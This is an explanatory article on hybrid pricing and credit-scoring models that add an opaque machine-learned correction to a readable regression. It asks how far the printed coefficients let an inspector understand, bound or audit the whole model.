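# Does a transparent model with an opaque correction give real oversight?

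## What is a transparent model with an opaque correction?

A transparent model with an opaque correction, or hybrid model, is a prediction system with two parts whose outputs add up to one score. The transparent part is a rule that a person can read and work out by hand, usually a regression with its list of coefficients. The opaque correction is a machine-learned component that raises or lowers the rule's prediction case by case, using too much arithmetic for a person to usefully follow. Insurers use hybrids to set premiums, and lenders use them to score applicants. Neural networks that combine named concepts with an unlabelled channel have a similar structure. Hybrids appeal to regulators and internal auditors because part of the system has a formula they can read. How much they can learn about the whole system from that formula depends on what the correction does.

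### The readable part

Motor insurers mostly price with a generalised linear model, or GLM. Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023), in *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, call it the industry standard for predicting how often policyholders claim and how much their claims cost. The model multiplies each fact about the policy by a weight, the coefficient, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed function. For claim counts that function is usually the exponential, so the adding happens on a logarithmic scale, which statisticians call the link scale:

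log(expected claims per year) = intercept + coefficient₁ × input₁ + coefficient₂ × input₂ + …

Take an insurer with only three inputs, each either true (1) or false (0). The numbers are invented.

| Input | Coefficient | Effect on expected claims |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −3.00 | starts at 0.050 a year |
| Driver under 25 | +0.60 | multiplies by 1.82 |
| Lives in a city | +0.25 | multiplies by 1.28 |
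| Car over ten years old | −0.10 | multiplies by 0.90 |

Anyone with a pocket calculator can check a driver's expected claims and cost. A 22-year-old in a city with an old car gets −3.00 + 0.60 + 0.25 − 0.10 = −2.25. The exponential of −2.25 is 0.105 expected claims a year, or roughly one every nine and a half years. A six-month policy has half the exposure (time at risk) and so half the expected claims. If the average claim costs €2,000, this driver's expected cost is €211 a year before expenses and profit.

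In this model, being young multiplies the price by 1.82, whatever the car and wherever the driver lives. In real portfolios, the effect of one factor usually depends on others. Young drivers may be especially risky in powerful cars, for example. Statisticians call this an interaction, and a GLM misses it unless the modeller adds it. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* (2026) describes the GLM as the closest of the modern options to a traditional tariff, with interactions left to the modeller. Luteijn, Tam and Fan (2026) say in *Bridging transparency and predictive power* that GLMs have lasted because they are transparent and easy to validate and govern, but that capturing curves and interactions takes a great deal of manual work.

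### The correction

A hybrid adds one term to the sum, a function f learned from past claims:

log(expected claims per year) = GLM sum + f(inputs)

Undoing the logarithm turns the addition into multiplication, so the hybrid's prediction is the GLM's prediction times e^f. If f is +0.20 for the young city driver, the factor is 1.22 and the expected cost rises from €211 to €257. At −0.20, the factor is 0.82 and the expected cost falls to €173. The same value of f changes the expected cost by more euros when the GLM's prediction is higher.

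Insurers usually learn f in one of two ways. The first uses boosted trees. A decision tree sorts policies into groups by yes-or-no questions and gives each group one adjustment. Training starts from the GLM's predictions and adds small trees one at a time, each grown to reduce the remaining error and scaled down so that only a fraction of its adjustments is added. A single tree is easy to read, but a model that combines many of them is not. When Holvoet and colleagues trained stand-alone boosted models, they allowed up to 5,000 trees and scaled each tree's contribution to a hundredth.

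The alternative is a neural network, which passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function. Training changes the weights a little at a time to lower the deviance, a measure of how badly the predictions fit the data.

The correction may also use inputs that the GLM lacks. *Telematics Combined Actuarial Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Claim Count Data* (2023) describes a hybrid whose GLM takes the traditional rating factors, while its network also takes telematics data (recordings of how the customer drives). Someone who reads only the GLM's coefficients would not learn that driving behaviour affects the price.

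### Where the design came from

The best-known version is the Combined Actuarial Neural Network, or CANN. Wüthrich and Merz (2019) proposed it in *Yes, We CANN!*, a three-page editorial in the actuarial journal *ASTIN Bulletin*. Their stated aim was to make neural networks more acceptable to actuaries. Their formula is the one above with a network as f. The GLM's sum bypasses the network's hidden layers and goes straight to the output through what engineers call a skip connection. They describe the start of training as the crucial and subtle point. They set the coefficients to the values that the GLM reached on its own and the network's output weights to zero, so f is zero everywhere and the hybrid begins as an exact copy of the GLM. Training then searches for structure that the GLM has missed.

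Wüthrich (2019), in a lecture also called *Yes, we CANN!*, listed three complaints actuaries had about plain networks. The networks' prices depend on the random numbers used to start training. The networks do not build on the existing GLM. Their predictions, summed over the portfolio, may not match the observed claims, whereas a standard Poisson GLM guarantees this match on its training data. The CANN fixes the second problem directly, but it needs an extra fitting step to fix the third.

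The correction did improve accuracy. On a public French portfolio of 678,013 motor policies, Wüthrich reported that deviance on held-out data fell from 0.339 when everyone gets the same rate to 0.321 for a GLM with 48 parameters and 0.316 for a CANN with 792 more. The correction therefore added about a third as much improvement as the GLM had made over the flat rate. The numbers look close because claims are rare and largely a matter of luck. Wüthrich estimated that even the true rates would leave a deviance of about 0.303 in a portfolio with a 5% claim rate. König and Loser (2024), in *Claim Frequency Modeling in Insurance Pricing*, compared twelve models on the same portfolio for the German Actuarial Association and ranked boosted trees first and standard GLMs last, so there is still pressure to add something to the GLM.

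In this original case, Wüthrich and Merz wanted to improve predictions and test the GLM, and oversight played no part. The GLM is missing something if the correction helps substantially. Otherwise, they advise staying with the GLM. *Detection of Interacting Variables for Generalized Linear Models via Neural Networks* (2022) extends this test by using a CANN to find the strongest interaction missing from a GLM, so that an actuary can add it to the formula without using the correction itself to set prices.

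### Freezing the GLM or training both parts

An insurer can fit the GLM first, freeze its coefficients and train only f. *Detection of Interacting Variables* treats the GLM's predicted claims as if they were the policy's exposure and multiplies them by the network's output, which requires only the GLM's predictions, not the formula behind them. Freezing helps an inspector because the printed coefficients remain those of a complete model that actuaries can validate on its own.

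Joint training adjusts the coefficients and the network together, so the final coefficients need not belong to any GLM that would work alone. Splittgerber, Koenen and colleagues (2026) explain in *LiD-GLM* that a flexible network that receives the same inputs can absorb or cancel the linear effects in the coefficients. For example, a coefficient of +0.60 for young drivers, combined with an f that subtracts 0.25 for all of them, gives the same predictions as a coefficient of +0.35 without that subtraction, so the data cannot distinguish between the two. Freezing the coefficients fixes the values the insurer prints, but f can still offset them. Splittgerber and colleagues conclude that, for hybrids without constraints, nobody can guarantee how far the linear weights describe the model's behaviour.

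As a compromise, Wüthrich and Merz suggest keeping the coefficients frozen while training a single weight that multiplies the whole GLM sum. Holvoet and colleagues test a similar "flexible" CANN. With a weight of 0.8, the printed youth coefficient of +0.60 has an effective value of +0.48, so youth multiplies the price by 1.62 instead of 1.82. An inspector who has the coefficients but not the weight would misread the effect of every coefficient.

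### A good start is no guarantee

Training starts at the GLM's fit and lowers the deviance from there, so the hybrid fits the training data at least as well as the GLM. It can still do worse on new data, because f can fit chance patterns in the sample. Padayachy, Richman and Wüthrich (2026) write in *Tab-TRM* that the structure ensures the model never performs worse than the GLM, which is wrong for new data. Wüthrich and Merz had already qualified their recommendation with a caveat about over-fitting.

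Holvoet and colleagues found cases where a GLM predicted worse with a neural network correction than without one. They divided Australian, Belgian, French and Norwegian motor portfolios into six parts each and held out each part in turn for testing, which gave 24 comparisons. For claim frequency, the CANN with fixed output weights had a higher deviance (a worse fit) than the plain GLM in 6 comparisons, and the flexible version in none. For claim size, where there are far fewer records (4,624 in the Australian data, against 67,856 for frequency), the fixed version did worse in 14 and the flexible version in 17. Most of the differences are tiny, but on Belgian claim sizes, a statistical test on one held-out part favoured the plain GLM over both corrected versions.

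A correction fitted to past data may not hold up in later years. Luteijn and colleagues trained models on American life insurance records from 2012 to 2017 and tested them on 2018 and 2019. Measured as improvement over a standard mortality table, the plain GLM scored 0.0373 and boosted trees on top of that GLM scored 0.0433. The better version of the Interpretable Boosted Linear Model, a packaged GLM-plus-trees hybrid, scored 0.0323. Its lower score is hard to interpret because it starts from a cruder GLM and, as Luteijn and colleagues suspect, its booster may be unable to project a trend over calendar years forward. They class the highest-scoring model as a black-box benchmark, although it too is a GLM prediction multiplied by the output of boosted trees.

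### Two designs that look similar

Some researchers use "hybrid" for a system that sends each case to one component or the other. In the rule-based version in *Hybrid Predictive Model* (Wang and Lin, 2019), a case that satisfies one of a short set of rules gets its answer from the rules, and every other case goes to a black box. Wang and Lin define transparency as the percentage of cases that the readable component handles. At 70% transparency, an inspector can fully account for 70% of decisions and has no readable rule for the other 30%. Decisions from a GLM with a correction can't be divided this way, because any premium may depend on both the GLM and the correction.

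Even in routed systems, the percentage needs careful interpretation, because hybrids that behave identically can differ in transparency. *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models* (Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji, 2023) gives a toy example of four routed hybrids that return the same answer for every input but assign different regions to the simple component.

The other design uses a black box to make the predictions and fits an explanation to it afterwards. Wang and Lin object that such explanations only approximate the decision process, and that two explainers, or one explainer with two settings, can explain the same prediction differently. Ferry and colleagues add that ill-intentioned parties can manipulate these explanations. The GLM inside an additive hybrid is less open to these objections because its sum is part of the price calculation. It describes that part exactly, while an explanation fitted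 afterwards approximates the whole calculation.

### What an inspector may want to know

The oversight claim is that an inspector can learn enough about the whole hybrid by reading its transparent part, but people who make it often don't say what purpose that knowledge should serve. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers gave diverse and sometimes conflicting reasons for wanting interpretable models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) likewise treats debugging a model, understanding it and gaining people's trust as separate goals. For pricing and credit, four aims should be kept separate: predicting outputs, giving true reasons for a decision, finding faults and bounding harm.

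Foreseeing outputs is the easiest to test. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the prediction in reasonable time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, predicting the output for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, predicting the output after an input changes. A small GLM passes both tests. With the correction added, someone reading the coefficients expects €211 for the young city driver, but the insurer arrives at €257. Whether an error of that size matters depends on the use. For example, a lender with a fixed approval threshold may care only about errors for applicants close to it.

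Requiring true reasons is stricter, because a forecast can be right even when the explanation behind it is wrong. If the insurer tells this driver that age and address explain the price, it names two real terms in the sum but leaves out a factor of 1.22. Lipton asks how anyone could show that an explanation is correct and not merely appeasing, and he doubts even plain coefficients. In his example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weakened immunity.

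An inspector wants to know where the model is wrong before it hurts someone. Lipton retells a case in which a model gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively, but a triage system built on it would have taken that care away. In a GLM, the fault would appear as a negative coefficient for asthma. If the correction had learned the same pattern instead, the printed list of coefficients could look sensible. According to *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026), a claim to have located a fault should rest on a stable causal unit, predictable effects of intervening on it and clear criteria for success. A frozen coefficient comes close to meeting this standard, because if an inspector changes it and holds f fixed, the change in every price is predictable. A single tree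 out of thousands is further from meeting it.

Bounding harm is the only aim that requires limiting the correction but not understanding it. If the insurer clips f to the range from −0.20 to +0.20, no customer's expected cost can be more than 1.22 times or less than 0.82 times the GLM's figure, even if f is nonsense. The GLM can still be wrong, but its errors are in the part that people can read. Without such a limit, the coefficients provide no bound, however small the correction is on average, because the formula allows f to take any value for any customer.

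## How much of the prediction does the transparent part carry?

In a typical insurance hybrid, the GLM accounts for nearly all of the average price. Its share of the gain in accuracy ranges from about a third to nearly four-fifths in two studies of the same portfolio. Its share of the differences between customers is harder to determine. The claim that the GLM accounts for most of the prediction can therefore be true by one of these measures and false by another. An insurer checking that premiums will cover claims cares about the average, while a customer who pays more than a neighbour wants to know about the differences.

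### Level, differences and accuracy

The level is the average prediction over the whole portfolio. The French motor portfolio has 36,012 claims in 358,499 years of cover, or about 0.10 claims per year of cover. The GLM already matches the total on its training data, so the correction has little to adjust in the level. A model that predicts the same rate for everyone can also match the level, but it explains none of the differences in price. Padayachy and colleagues calculate that rate by dividing total claims by total time insured, which gives the same result as a GLM with only an intercept.

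Gawłowski and Wang (2025) report in *Interpretable Boosted GLM* that their correction multiplies the GLM's predictions by a factor that averages close to 1. This suggests that the correction changes total predicted claims little, but doesn't guarantee it. If a GLM predicts 0.05 claims for one customer and 0.20 for another, and the correction multiplies these predictions by 0.8 and 1.2, the average factor is exactly 1, but the total rises from 0.25 to 0.28.

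Accurate predictions for individuals don't guarantee an accurate total. In the benchmark by Holvoet and colleagues, a neural network correction on top of boosted trees had the lowest claim-frequency deviance on the Belgian data, but its predicted losses on held-out policies came to 97% of the observed total, against almost 100% for the plain GLM. On the French data, the GLM's predicted losses came to 95% of the total, and those of the network and trees to almost 100%.

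The differences between customers are harder to divide. On the link scale, the hybrid's score is the GLM's sum plus the correction f, so its variance across customers is:

variance of score = variance of GLM sum + variance of f + 2 × covariance of the two

If the GLM sums have a standard deviation of 0.5, the corrections have a standard deviation of 0.3, and the two are uncorrelated, the total variance is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34, and the GLM accounts for 74% of it. If the corrections tend to lower high GLM sums and raise low ones, with a correlation of −0.5, the total variance is only 0.19. The GLM's own variance is 132% of that, which can't be a share because it exceeds 100%. The explained variability ratio (EVR) is one attempt to get a usable figure.

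Holvoet and colleagues found that GLM and CANN predictions for claim frequency had a similar spread in all four of their portfolios. This doesn't show how much the opaque correction changes individual predictions, because two models can have identical spreads and still disagree about which customers are expensive.

Accuracy depends on how closely the predictions match actual claims, so a correction can change many prices without improving accuracy. A correction made of random numbers, for example, would make the predictions worse. To measure the GLM's share of the gain in accuracy, one can calculate how much the GLM and the whole hybrid each lower the deviance on new data compared with the single-rate model, then divide the first reduction by the second.

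### The Interpretable Boosted Linear Model

Gawłowski and Wang's hybrid, the Interpretable Boosted Linear Model (IBLM), adds boosted trees to a GLM with a log link, and both parts use the same inputs. Gawłowski and Wang use SHAP values to restate the booster's output as changes to each customer's coefficients, but this doesn't alter the predictions.

They tested IBLM on the French portfolio, using 70% of the policies for training, 15% to decide when to stop adding trees and 15% for the final test. For comparison, they trained XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, without a GLM.

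| Model | Test deviance | Improvement over a single rate | Relative to IBLM's improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rate for everyone | 1.4195 | | |
| GLM | 1.3606 | 0.0589 | 34% |
| IBLM | 1.2475 | 0.1720 | 100% |
| XGBoost alone | 1.2386 | 0.1809 | 105% |

The GLM therefore supplies about 34% of the hybrid's improvement over a flat rate, and the correction supplies about 66%. By this count, an inspector who reads only the GLM's coefficients misses the source of most of the improvement.

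*IBLM*, the guide to the software package (Gawlowski and Beard, 2025), reports deviances of 1.4071 for the single rate, 1.3484 for the GLM and 1.2340 for the hybrid. The GLM again accounts for 34% of the hybrid's improvement over the single rate. This is a weak replication, because the two analyses use the same software, data and design, and one author worked on both.

The 34% also depends on crediting the GLM first. XGBoost alone did slightly better than the hybrid, so boosted trees can capture everything useful in the GLM, or something just as good. This GLM therefore wasn't needed for accuracy, and its value in the hybrid is that people can read it.

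### One policy

The average share is a poor guide to any one customer's prediction. Gawłowski and Wang work through a policy from the test set: a 61-year-old driver with a two-year-old petrol car in a densely populated area. The GLM predicts 0.2942 claims a year and the hybrid 0.1114. The correction multiplies the GLM's figure by 0.38, a cut of 62%. At an invented average cost of €2,000 a claim, the expected annual cost falls from €588 to €223. Someone who correctly calculated the GLM's prediction by hand would get more than two and a half times the hybrid's figure.

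This driver's lack of a claim is weak support for Gawłowski and Wang's conclusion that the correction went in the right direction. There were 36,012 claims across 678,013 policies, so at least 94.7% of policies had none, and for each of those a lower prediction is closer to the outcome. A correction that cut every prediction by 62% would pass this test on all of those policies, but the insurer would collect far too little to pay its claims.

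If the policy ran for a full year, a Poisson model gives a 75% chance of no claim under the GLM's prediction of 0.2942 claims and an 89% chance under the hybrid's prediction of 0.1114. The claim-free year is only 1.2 times as likely under the hybrid's prediction, so it is weak evidence for the correction. One policy can show how far the correction may move a price, but testing whether the price should have moved that far requires a large group of similar policies.

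### How good was the GLM?

The main weakness of the 34% figure is that Gawłowski and Wang put little work into the GLM, describing their data processing and feature engineering as minimal. Numerical inputs such as the driver's age have a linear effect on the link scale. The age coefficient is 0.0008 a year, so a driver of 80 gets a prediction only 5% higher than an otherwise identical driver of 20. In Holvoet and colleagues' models of the French data, predicted claim frequency falls with age and then rises again among the oldest drivers, a pattern that a single linear term can't capture.

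A working actuary would build more into the GLM than IBLM does. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) uses a textbook GLM for the same portfolio as its baseline and calls it a standard actuarial pricing model. That GLM includes polynomials and splines (curves joined from simple pieces) for the numerical inputs, plus selected interactions, and an inspector can read all of these in the formula. In IBLM, the booster has to find these curves and interactions, so their effect on the prediction is counted as part of the correction.

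The CANN results in Wüthrich's 2019 lecture suggest how much the choice of GLM matters. His GLM supplied about 78% of the hybrid's improvement on the same portfolio, against 34% in IBLM. The corrections also differed, since his was a neural network and IBLM's consists of boosted trees, which often do better on this kind of data. Gawłowski and Wang left the booster's settings at their defaults, and tuning them might have raised the correction's share further.

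Holvoet and colleagues ran a broader benchmark, first published in 2023, with more careful GLMs. They first fitted a flexible model that used a smooth curve for each numerical input and allowed interactions between inputs. They then used a regression tree to cut the curves into bands, such as age groups, and fitted the GLM to the banded data. The table gives the average claim-frequency deviance over their six held-out parts. The flexible CANN is the version with a trainable weight on the GLM's sum.

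| Portfolio | Policies | GLM | Fixed CANN | Flexible CANN | Reduction, flexible CANN against GLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 67,856 | 0.3745 | 0.3746 | 0.3730 | 0.4% |
| Belgium | 163,212 | 0.5319 | 0.5316 | 0.5294 | 0.5% |
| France | 668,897 | 0.2443 | 0.2439 | 0.2421 | 0.9% |
| Norway | 183,999 | 0.2701 | 0.2701 | 0.2701 | 0.0% |

IBLM's correction lowered its GLM's deviance by 8.3%. On nearly the same French policies, the flexible CANN's deviance was 0.9% lower than the careful GLM's, and that of the best model in the benchmark, the network on top of boosted trees, was 2.0% lower. The comparison is rough, because the deviances in the two studies are on different scales and Holvoet and colleagues left out policies whose claims had no recorded amount. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that a better GLM could have captured much of what IBLM's correction added.

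Some of the flexible CANN's gain over the GLM may come from the weight it puts on the GLM's sum, a weight that an insurer could publish, rather than from the opaque network. The fixed version barely improved on the GLM in any country. On one held-out part of the Australian and Belgian data, a statistical test favoured the flexible version over the GLM but did not favour the fixed one. The benchmark doesn't separate the weight's effect from the network's. It also has no single-rate model, so the GLM's percentage share can't be calculated as it can for IBLM.

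Holvoet and colleagues then tried to move what the opaque model had learned back into a formula. They used their best hybrid, the network on boosted trees, to choose the bands and interactions for a new GLM. For France, the original GLM had six terms and no interactions, while the new one had seventeen terms, including nine interactions. On one held-out part of the data, the new GLM lowered the deviance from 0.2761 to 0.2738, about a third of the way to the hybrid's 0.2695. It also did slightly better than the flexible CANN built on the original GLM (0.2743). However, the new formula is much longer, and for Australia and Belgium the new GLMs showed no statistically significant gain over the originals.

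Two models can have nearly the same deviance across a portfolio and still price some customers very differently. Holvoet and colleagues compared the new GLM with the hybrid on three French customer profiles. The GLM predicted 0.020 claims for the low-risk profile and 0.106 for the medium-risk one, while the hybrid predicted 0.021 and 0.101. For the high-risk profile, a 72-year-old in Corsica with a poor claims record, the GLM predicted 0.361 and the hybrid 0.519, which is 44% more.

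### What happens with more data

A GLM has few parameters, so its accuracy levels off with relatively little data. A more flexible model can keep finding weaker patterns as the portfolio grows, so the correction's share might grow too. *Scaling Laws, Tabular Data and Actuarial Ratemaking Models* measures how the performance of stand-alone models changes with the amount of data, training each model on growing samples and testing it on the same held-out records. The data come from a private motor portfolio with about 4.5 million records and a million years of cover, nearly three times the exposure in the French data.

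| Training records | GLM deviance | Best neural network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 million | 0.29343 | 0.29282 | 0.00061 |
| 0.4 million | 0.29284 | 0.29217 | 0.00067 |
| 1.0 million | 0.29236 | 0.29147 | 0.00089 |
| 2.0 million | 0.29212 | 0.29104 | 0.00108 |
| 3.0 million | 0.29204 | 0.29021 | 0.00183 |
| 4.0 million | 0.29200 | 0.28984 | 0.00216 |

The gap in deviance between the GLM and the best network more than triples as the data grows. Between 2 and 4 million records, the GLM's deviance falls by 0.00012 and the best network's by ten times as much. With the full data, the largest network in the study widens the gap to 0.00315, which is still only about 1% of the GLM's deviance. That network has about 32 million parameters, compared with roughly 600 for the GLM. About 95% of the records have no claim, so luck accounts for much of the deviance here too.

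The study also fits a curve to each type of model to estimate how fast it approaches the lowest deviance that looks attainable. Each doubling of the data closes about 6% of the remaining gap for the GLM and about 19% for TabM, a network that averages the predictions of many slightly different versions of itself.

With little data, a more flexible model can predict worse. At 0.2 million records, the best ordinary feed-forward network had a deviance of 0.29424, worse than the GLM's. The table also somewhat overstates the networks' performance, because its network column shows whichever network did best on the test records at each data size.

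If hybrids follow the same pattern, the correction will account for more of the prediction at a large insurer than at a small one, even if both use the same kind of GLM. An inspector could not assume that a share measured on one portfolio would hold on a bigger one, or on the same one five years later. Holvoet and colleagues' results fit this pattern only loosely. The correction improved predictions most on the French portfolio, their largest, but barely improved them on the Norwegian one, even though it has more policies than the Belgian one. The Norwegian portfolio has only four inputs, so there may have been few patterns left to find.

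The scaling study does not test hybrids or boosted trees, though. Its GLM sorts numerical inputs into bands, so it can fit curves, but it has no interactions. Some of the growing gap may therefore come from interactions that an actuary with 4 million records could find and add to the formula.

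## Do the coefficients describe what the whole model does?

An inspector can read from a coefficient how the prediction changes when one input changes and the others stay the same. This holds for every customer in a GLM on its own, but in a hybrid it holds only if the correction does not also respond to that input. The correction usually receives every input that the GLM has.

### One model, many lists of coefficients

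Rügamer, Kolb and Klein (2020), in *Semi-Structured Deep Distributional Regression*, set out the problem for regressions that share their inputs with a neural network. Write a customer's score as the inputs x weighted by the coefficients w, plus the network's correction d(x). Then for any list of numbers m:

x·w + d(x) = x·(w + m) + [d(x) − x·m]

The two sides have different coefficients and different corrections, but they give every customer the same score. Youth coefficients of +0.60 and +0.35 could therefore lead to identical prices in the earlier example, and so could even −0.60 if the network were flexible enough. Statisticians say such coefficients are not identified.

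Rügamer (2023), in *A New PHO-rmula for Improved Performance of Semi-Structured Networks*, measured the error in the estimated coefficients on simulated data, where the true coefficients lay between −2.5 and 2.5. When he trained both parts of the model together without a constraint, the typical error was above 1.5 in most settings, which is about the average size of the true coefficients.

The true coefficients are unknown for real data, but one can check whether similarly good models have similar coefficients. Splittgerber and colleagues compared the 20 best hybrids from each split of a small dataset on cars' fuel consumption. The coefficients varied widely between hybrids, even though the design limits how sharply the network can respond to its inputs. Most of that variation disappeared when they applied the standard remedy, orthogonalisation.

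### How orthogonalisation works

The remedy moves everything a linear formula can express from the correction into the coefficients. In an invented example, a portfolio has equal numbers of drivers in four groups, a youth coefficient of +0.60 and a city coefficient of +0.25.

| Driver | Correction after training | Part that a linear formula can express | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, outside a city | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
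| Older, in a city | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Young, outside a city | −0.30 | −0.25 | −0.05 |
| Young, in a city | −0.20 | −0.25 | +0.05 |

The analyst runs an ordinary linear regression of the correction on the GLM's inputs. The correction is on average 0.25 lower for young drivers and no different in cities. The analyst subtracts this fitted part from the correction and adds the regression's coefficients to the GLM's, so the youth coefficient falls from +0.60 to +0.35 while every driver's score stays the same. If X holds the inputs plus a column of ones and f holds the corrections, the fitted part is X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀf. The remainder is uncorrelated with (orthogonal to) every input in the linear part.

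Rügamer, Kolb and Klein built this projection into the network, so that it applies throughout training. Rügamer later found that this can severely weaken the correction, and that it removes the correction entirely if the network trains on batches with fewer cases than the linear part has inputs. On a benchmark dataset about airfoils, a hybrid with the projection built in had a mean squared error of 113, only slightly better than the 119 of an additive model with no network. When he trained the hybrid freely and projected afterwards, the error was 14. Projecting afterwards cannot reduce accuracy, because it doesn't change the predictions.

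### Unique coefficients can still mislead

Orthogonalisation makes the coefficients unique, but it does not limit the size of the remaining correction. Suppose the last column of the table held ±0.50 instead of ±0.05. The youth coefficient would still be +0.35, which suggests that youth multiplies expected claims by 1.42 everywhere. In the full model, youth would multiply them by 3.86 in a city and by 0.52 outside one. The coefficient averages these two opposite effects, so it does not describe either group.

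The average also depends on who the customers are. If three-quarters of both age groups lived in cities, the same calculation would give a youth coefficient of +0.85, even though no driver's price had changed. An insurer that repeats the orthogonalisation every year could therefore publish new coefficients even if its tariff hasn't changed.

*deepregression* (2021) explains that the projection stops the network from learning straight-line effects of single inputs but still lets it learn interactions among inputs, however complicated. If the formula is purely linear, the network can also learn curved effects of single inputs. An inspector therefore needs to know how much the remaining correction contributes to the model's predictions, and the most direct attempt to measure this comes from credit scoring.

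### findr and its three measures

Medina-Olivares, Lessmann and Crook (2026), in *FINDR*, describe a hybrid that predicts whether a borrower will default. Its transparent part is a logistic regression, the GLM for yes-or-no outcomes, and its correction is a neural network:

log-odds of default = β₀ + x·β + network(z)

The log-odds, or logit, is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. The network's inputs z may be the same as x or include others, such as text. During training, findr removes the part of the network's internal features that is linear in the regression's inputs, so the coefficients capture the linear effects. Training can also penalise differences in scores between two groups, such as younger and older borrowers. The penalty compares the groups' whole score distributions, separately for people who defaulted and people who repaid,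 and λ sets its weight.

Medina-Olivares and colleagues call unique coefficients a necessary condition for interpretation and treat the rest as something to measure. The explained variability ratio (EVR) is the transparent part's share of the variation in scores:

EVR = variance of the regression's log-odds ÷ variance of the full log-odds

The projection makes the two parts uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total and the EVR can't exceed 100%, although it can for an ordinary hybrid. Rügamer had defined the same ratio in 2023. In the driver example, the EVR falls from 95% to 16% when the remaining corrections grow from ±0.05 to ±0.50, even though the coefficients stay the same.

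The decision disagreement rate (DDR) is the share of borrowers for whom the regression alone and the full model give different decisions. The study puts the cutoff at log-odds of zero, which is a 50% probability of default:

DDR = share of borrowers for whom the regression's log-odds and the full log-odds fall on opposite sides of 0

The counterfactual sign error rate (CSER) tests the direction of each coefficient. For input j, one moves every borrower's value by a small step δ in the direction that the coefficient associates with higher risk, then counts how often the full model's score falls instead:

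CSERⱼ = share of borrowers for whom log-odds(after the step) < log-odds(before the step)

The step has to change the input in both parts, since the regression alone would always raise the score. A CSER of 0 means the coefficient has the right direction for everyone, and a CSER of 50% means it is no better than chance. The measure counts a tiny fall the same as a large one. Medina-Olivares and colleagues also give no value for δ, which makes their figures harder to reproduce. The study replaces each category, such as a type of job, with a number based on past defaults, so a step can land between two categories and may not correspond to any possible borrower.

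A variance share for one input can miss effects that pass through other inputs, so it is important to test the whole model's response. Splittgerber and colleagues calculated such a share for each input of a model that predicts strokes. The model's predictions followed a curve as body mass index changed, partly because body mass index altered the contributions of other inputs, such as high blood pressure. Yet body mass index had a share of 1.00, which suggests that its coefficient fully describes its effect.

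### Results on simulated data

Medina-Olivares and colleagues first simulated 10,000 borrowers with six inputs and trained each model ten times. When the true log-odds were linear, findr behaved like a plain logistic regression, with an EVR of 100% and a DDR and CSER of zero. When they added curves and interactions, the EVR fell to 56% and the regression alone gave a different decision for 12.3% of borrowers. The highest CSER for any input was only 3.8%.

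In both simulations, findr's coefficients stayed close to those of a logistic regression. A reader who saw only the coefficients could not have told which model relied heavily on its network.

The fairness penalty moved the measures in opposite directions. As λ rose from 0 to 1 in the complex simulation, the DDR fell from 12.3% to 6.8%, while the worst input's CSER rose from 3.8% to 42.4%. One possible reason is that the penalty shrank the coefficient of the input that differed most between the groups, and the network can more easily outweigh a small coefficient. An inspector who tracked only the DDR would have thought the coefficients were becoming a better guide to what the whole model does.

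### Results on eight credit datasets

The next test used eight public datasets, ranging from 1,000 applicants (South German) to 233,154 loans (Vehicle Loan), with a fifth of each held out for testing. The table gives averages over ten training runs without the fairness penalty. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, so random guessing scores 0.5.

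| Dataset | Default rate | AUC, logistic regression | AUC, findr | EVR | DDR | CSER, worst input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas | 26.4% | 0.589 | 0.597 | 98.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
| South German | 30.0% | 0.818 | 0.823 | 95.7% | 3.0% | 15.8% |
| PAKDD 2010 | 26.1% | 0.582 | 0.587 | 94.6% | 2.8% | 4.4% |
| MyHome | 40.0% | 0.615 | 0.616 | 93.5% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Vehicle Loan | 21.7% | 0.631 | 0.641 | 80.5% | 0.4% | 20.4% |
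| UK Credit | 4.0% | 0.712 | 0.722 | 74.9% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| Taiwan | 22.1% | 0.722 | 0.774 | 52.7% | 8.4% | 47.0% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 6.7% | 0.669 | 0.850 | 39.9% | 3.4% | 21.5% |

The case for reading the coefficients alone is strongest on Thomas. The regression accounts for 98.1% of the variation in scores, and its decisions differ from the full model's for 0.5% of applicants, or about one person in a test set of 245. The coefficients describe the full model well, but that model predicts only a little better than guessing. A high EVR can mean just that the network learned almost nothing beyond the regression.

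On the Taiwan data, the network makes the model considerably more accurate, but the coefficients lose much of their meaning. About half of the variation in scores comes from the correction. The regression alone would decide differently for 8.4% of clients, roughly 500 of the 6,000 in the test set. For the worst input, the full model moves against the coefficient's direction 47% of the time, so the sign is almost useless for predicting that input's effect on a particular client. Even the lowest CSER for any input is 8.8%. Medina-Olivares and colleagues label the coefficients generically, so a reader can't tell whether the worst one belongs to a minor input or to something as important as payment history.

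Some of these figures vary widely between training runs on the same data. In Give Me Some Credit, the worst input's CSER averages 21.5% with a standard deviation of 19.5 points, so the coefficients of two equally legitimate versions of the model could be misleading to very different degrees. The Taiwan and UK Credit figures vary much less. The measures also change with the fairness penalty. A small penalty (λ = 0.1) raised the EVR from 80.5% to 91.6% in Vehicle Loan and lowered it from 93.5% to 87.6% in MyHome. A lender would therefore have to measure the exact model it uses.

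Part of the correction in the low-EVR datasets may be structure that a formula could capture. findr's regression fits a straight line to each numerical input, much like the bare GLM in the Interpretable Boosted Linear Model. Medina-Olivares and colleagues mention that an additive model with curves could replace findr's regression. That would probably raise the EVR wherever the network is mostly fitting curves in single inputs, though the study doesn't test this.

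### Why UK Credit's zero says little

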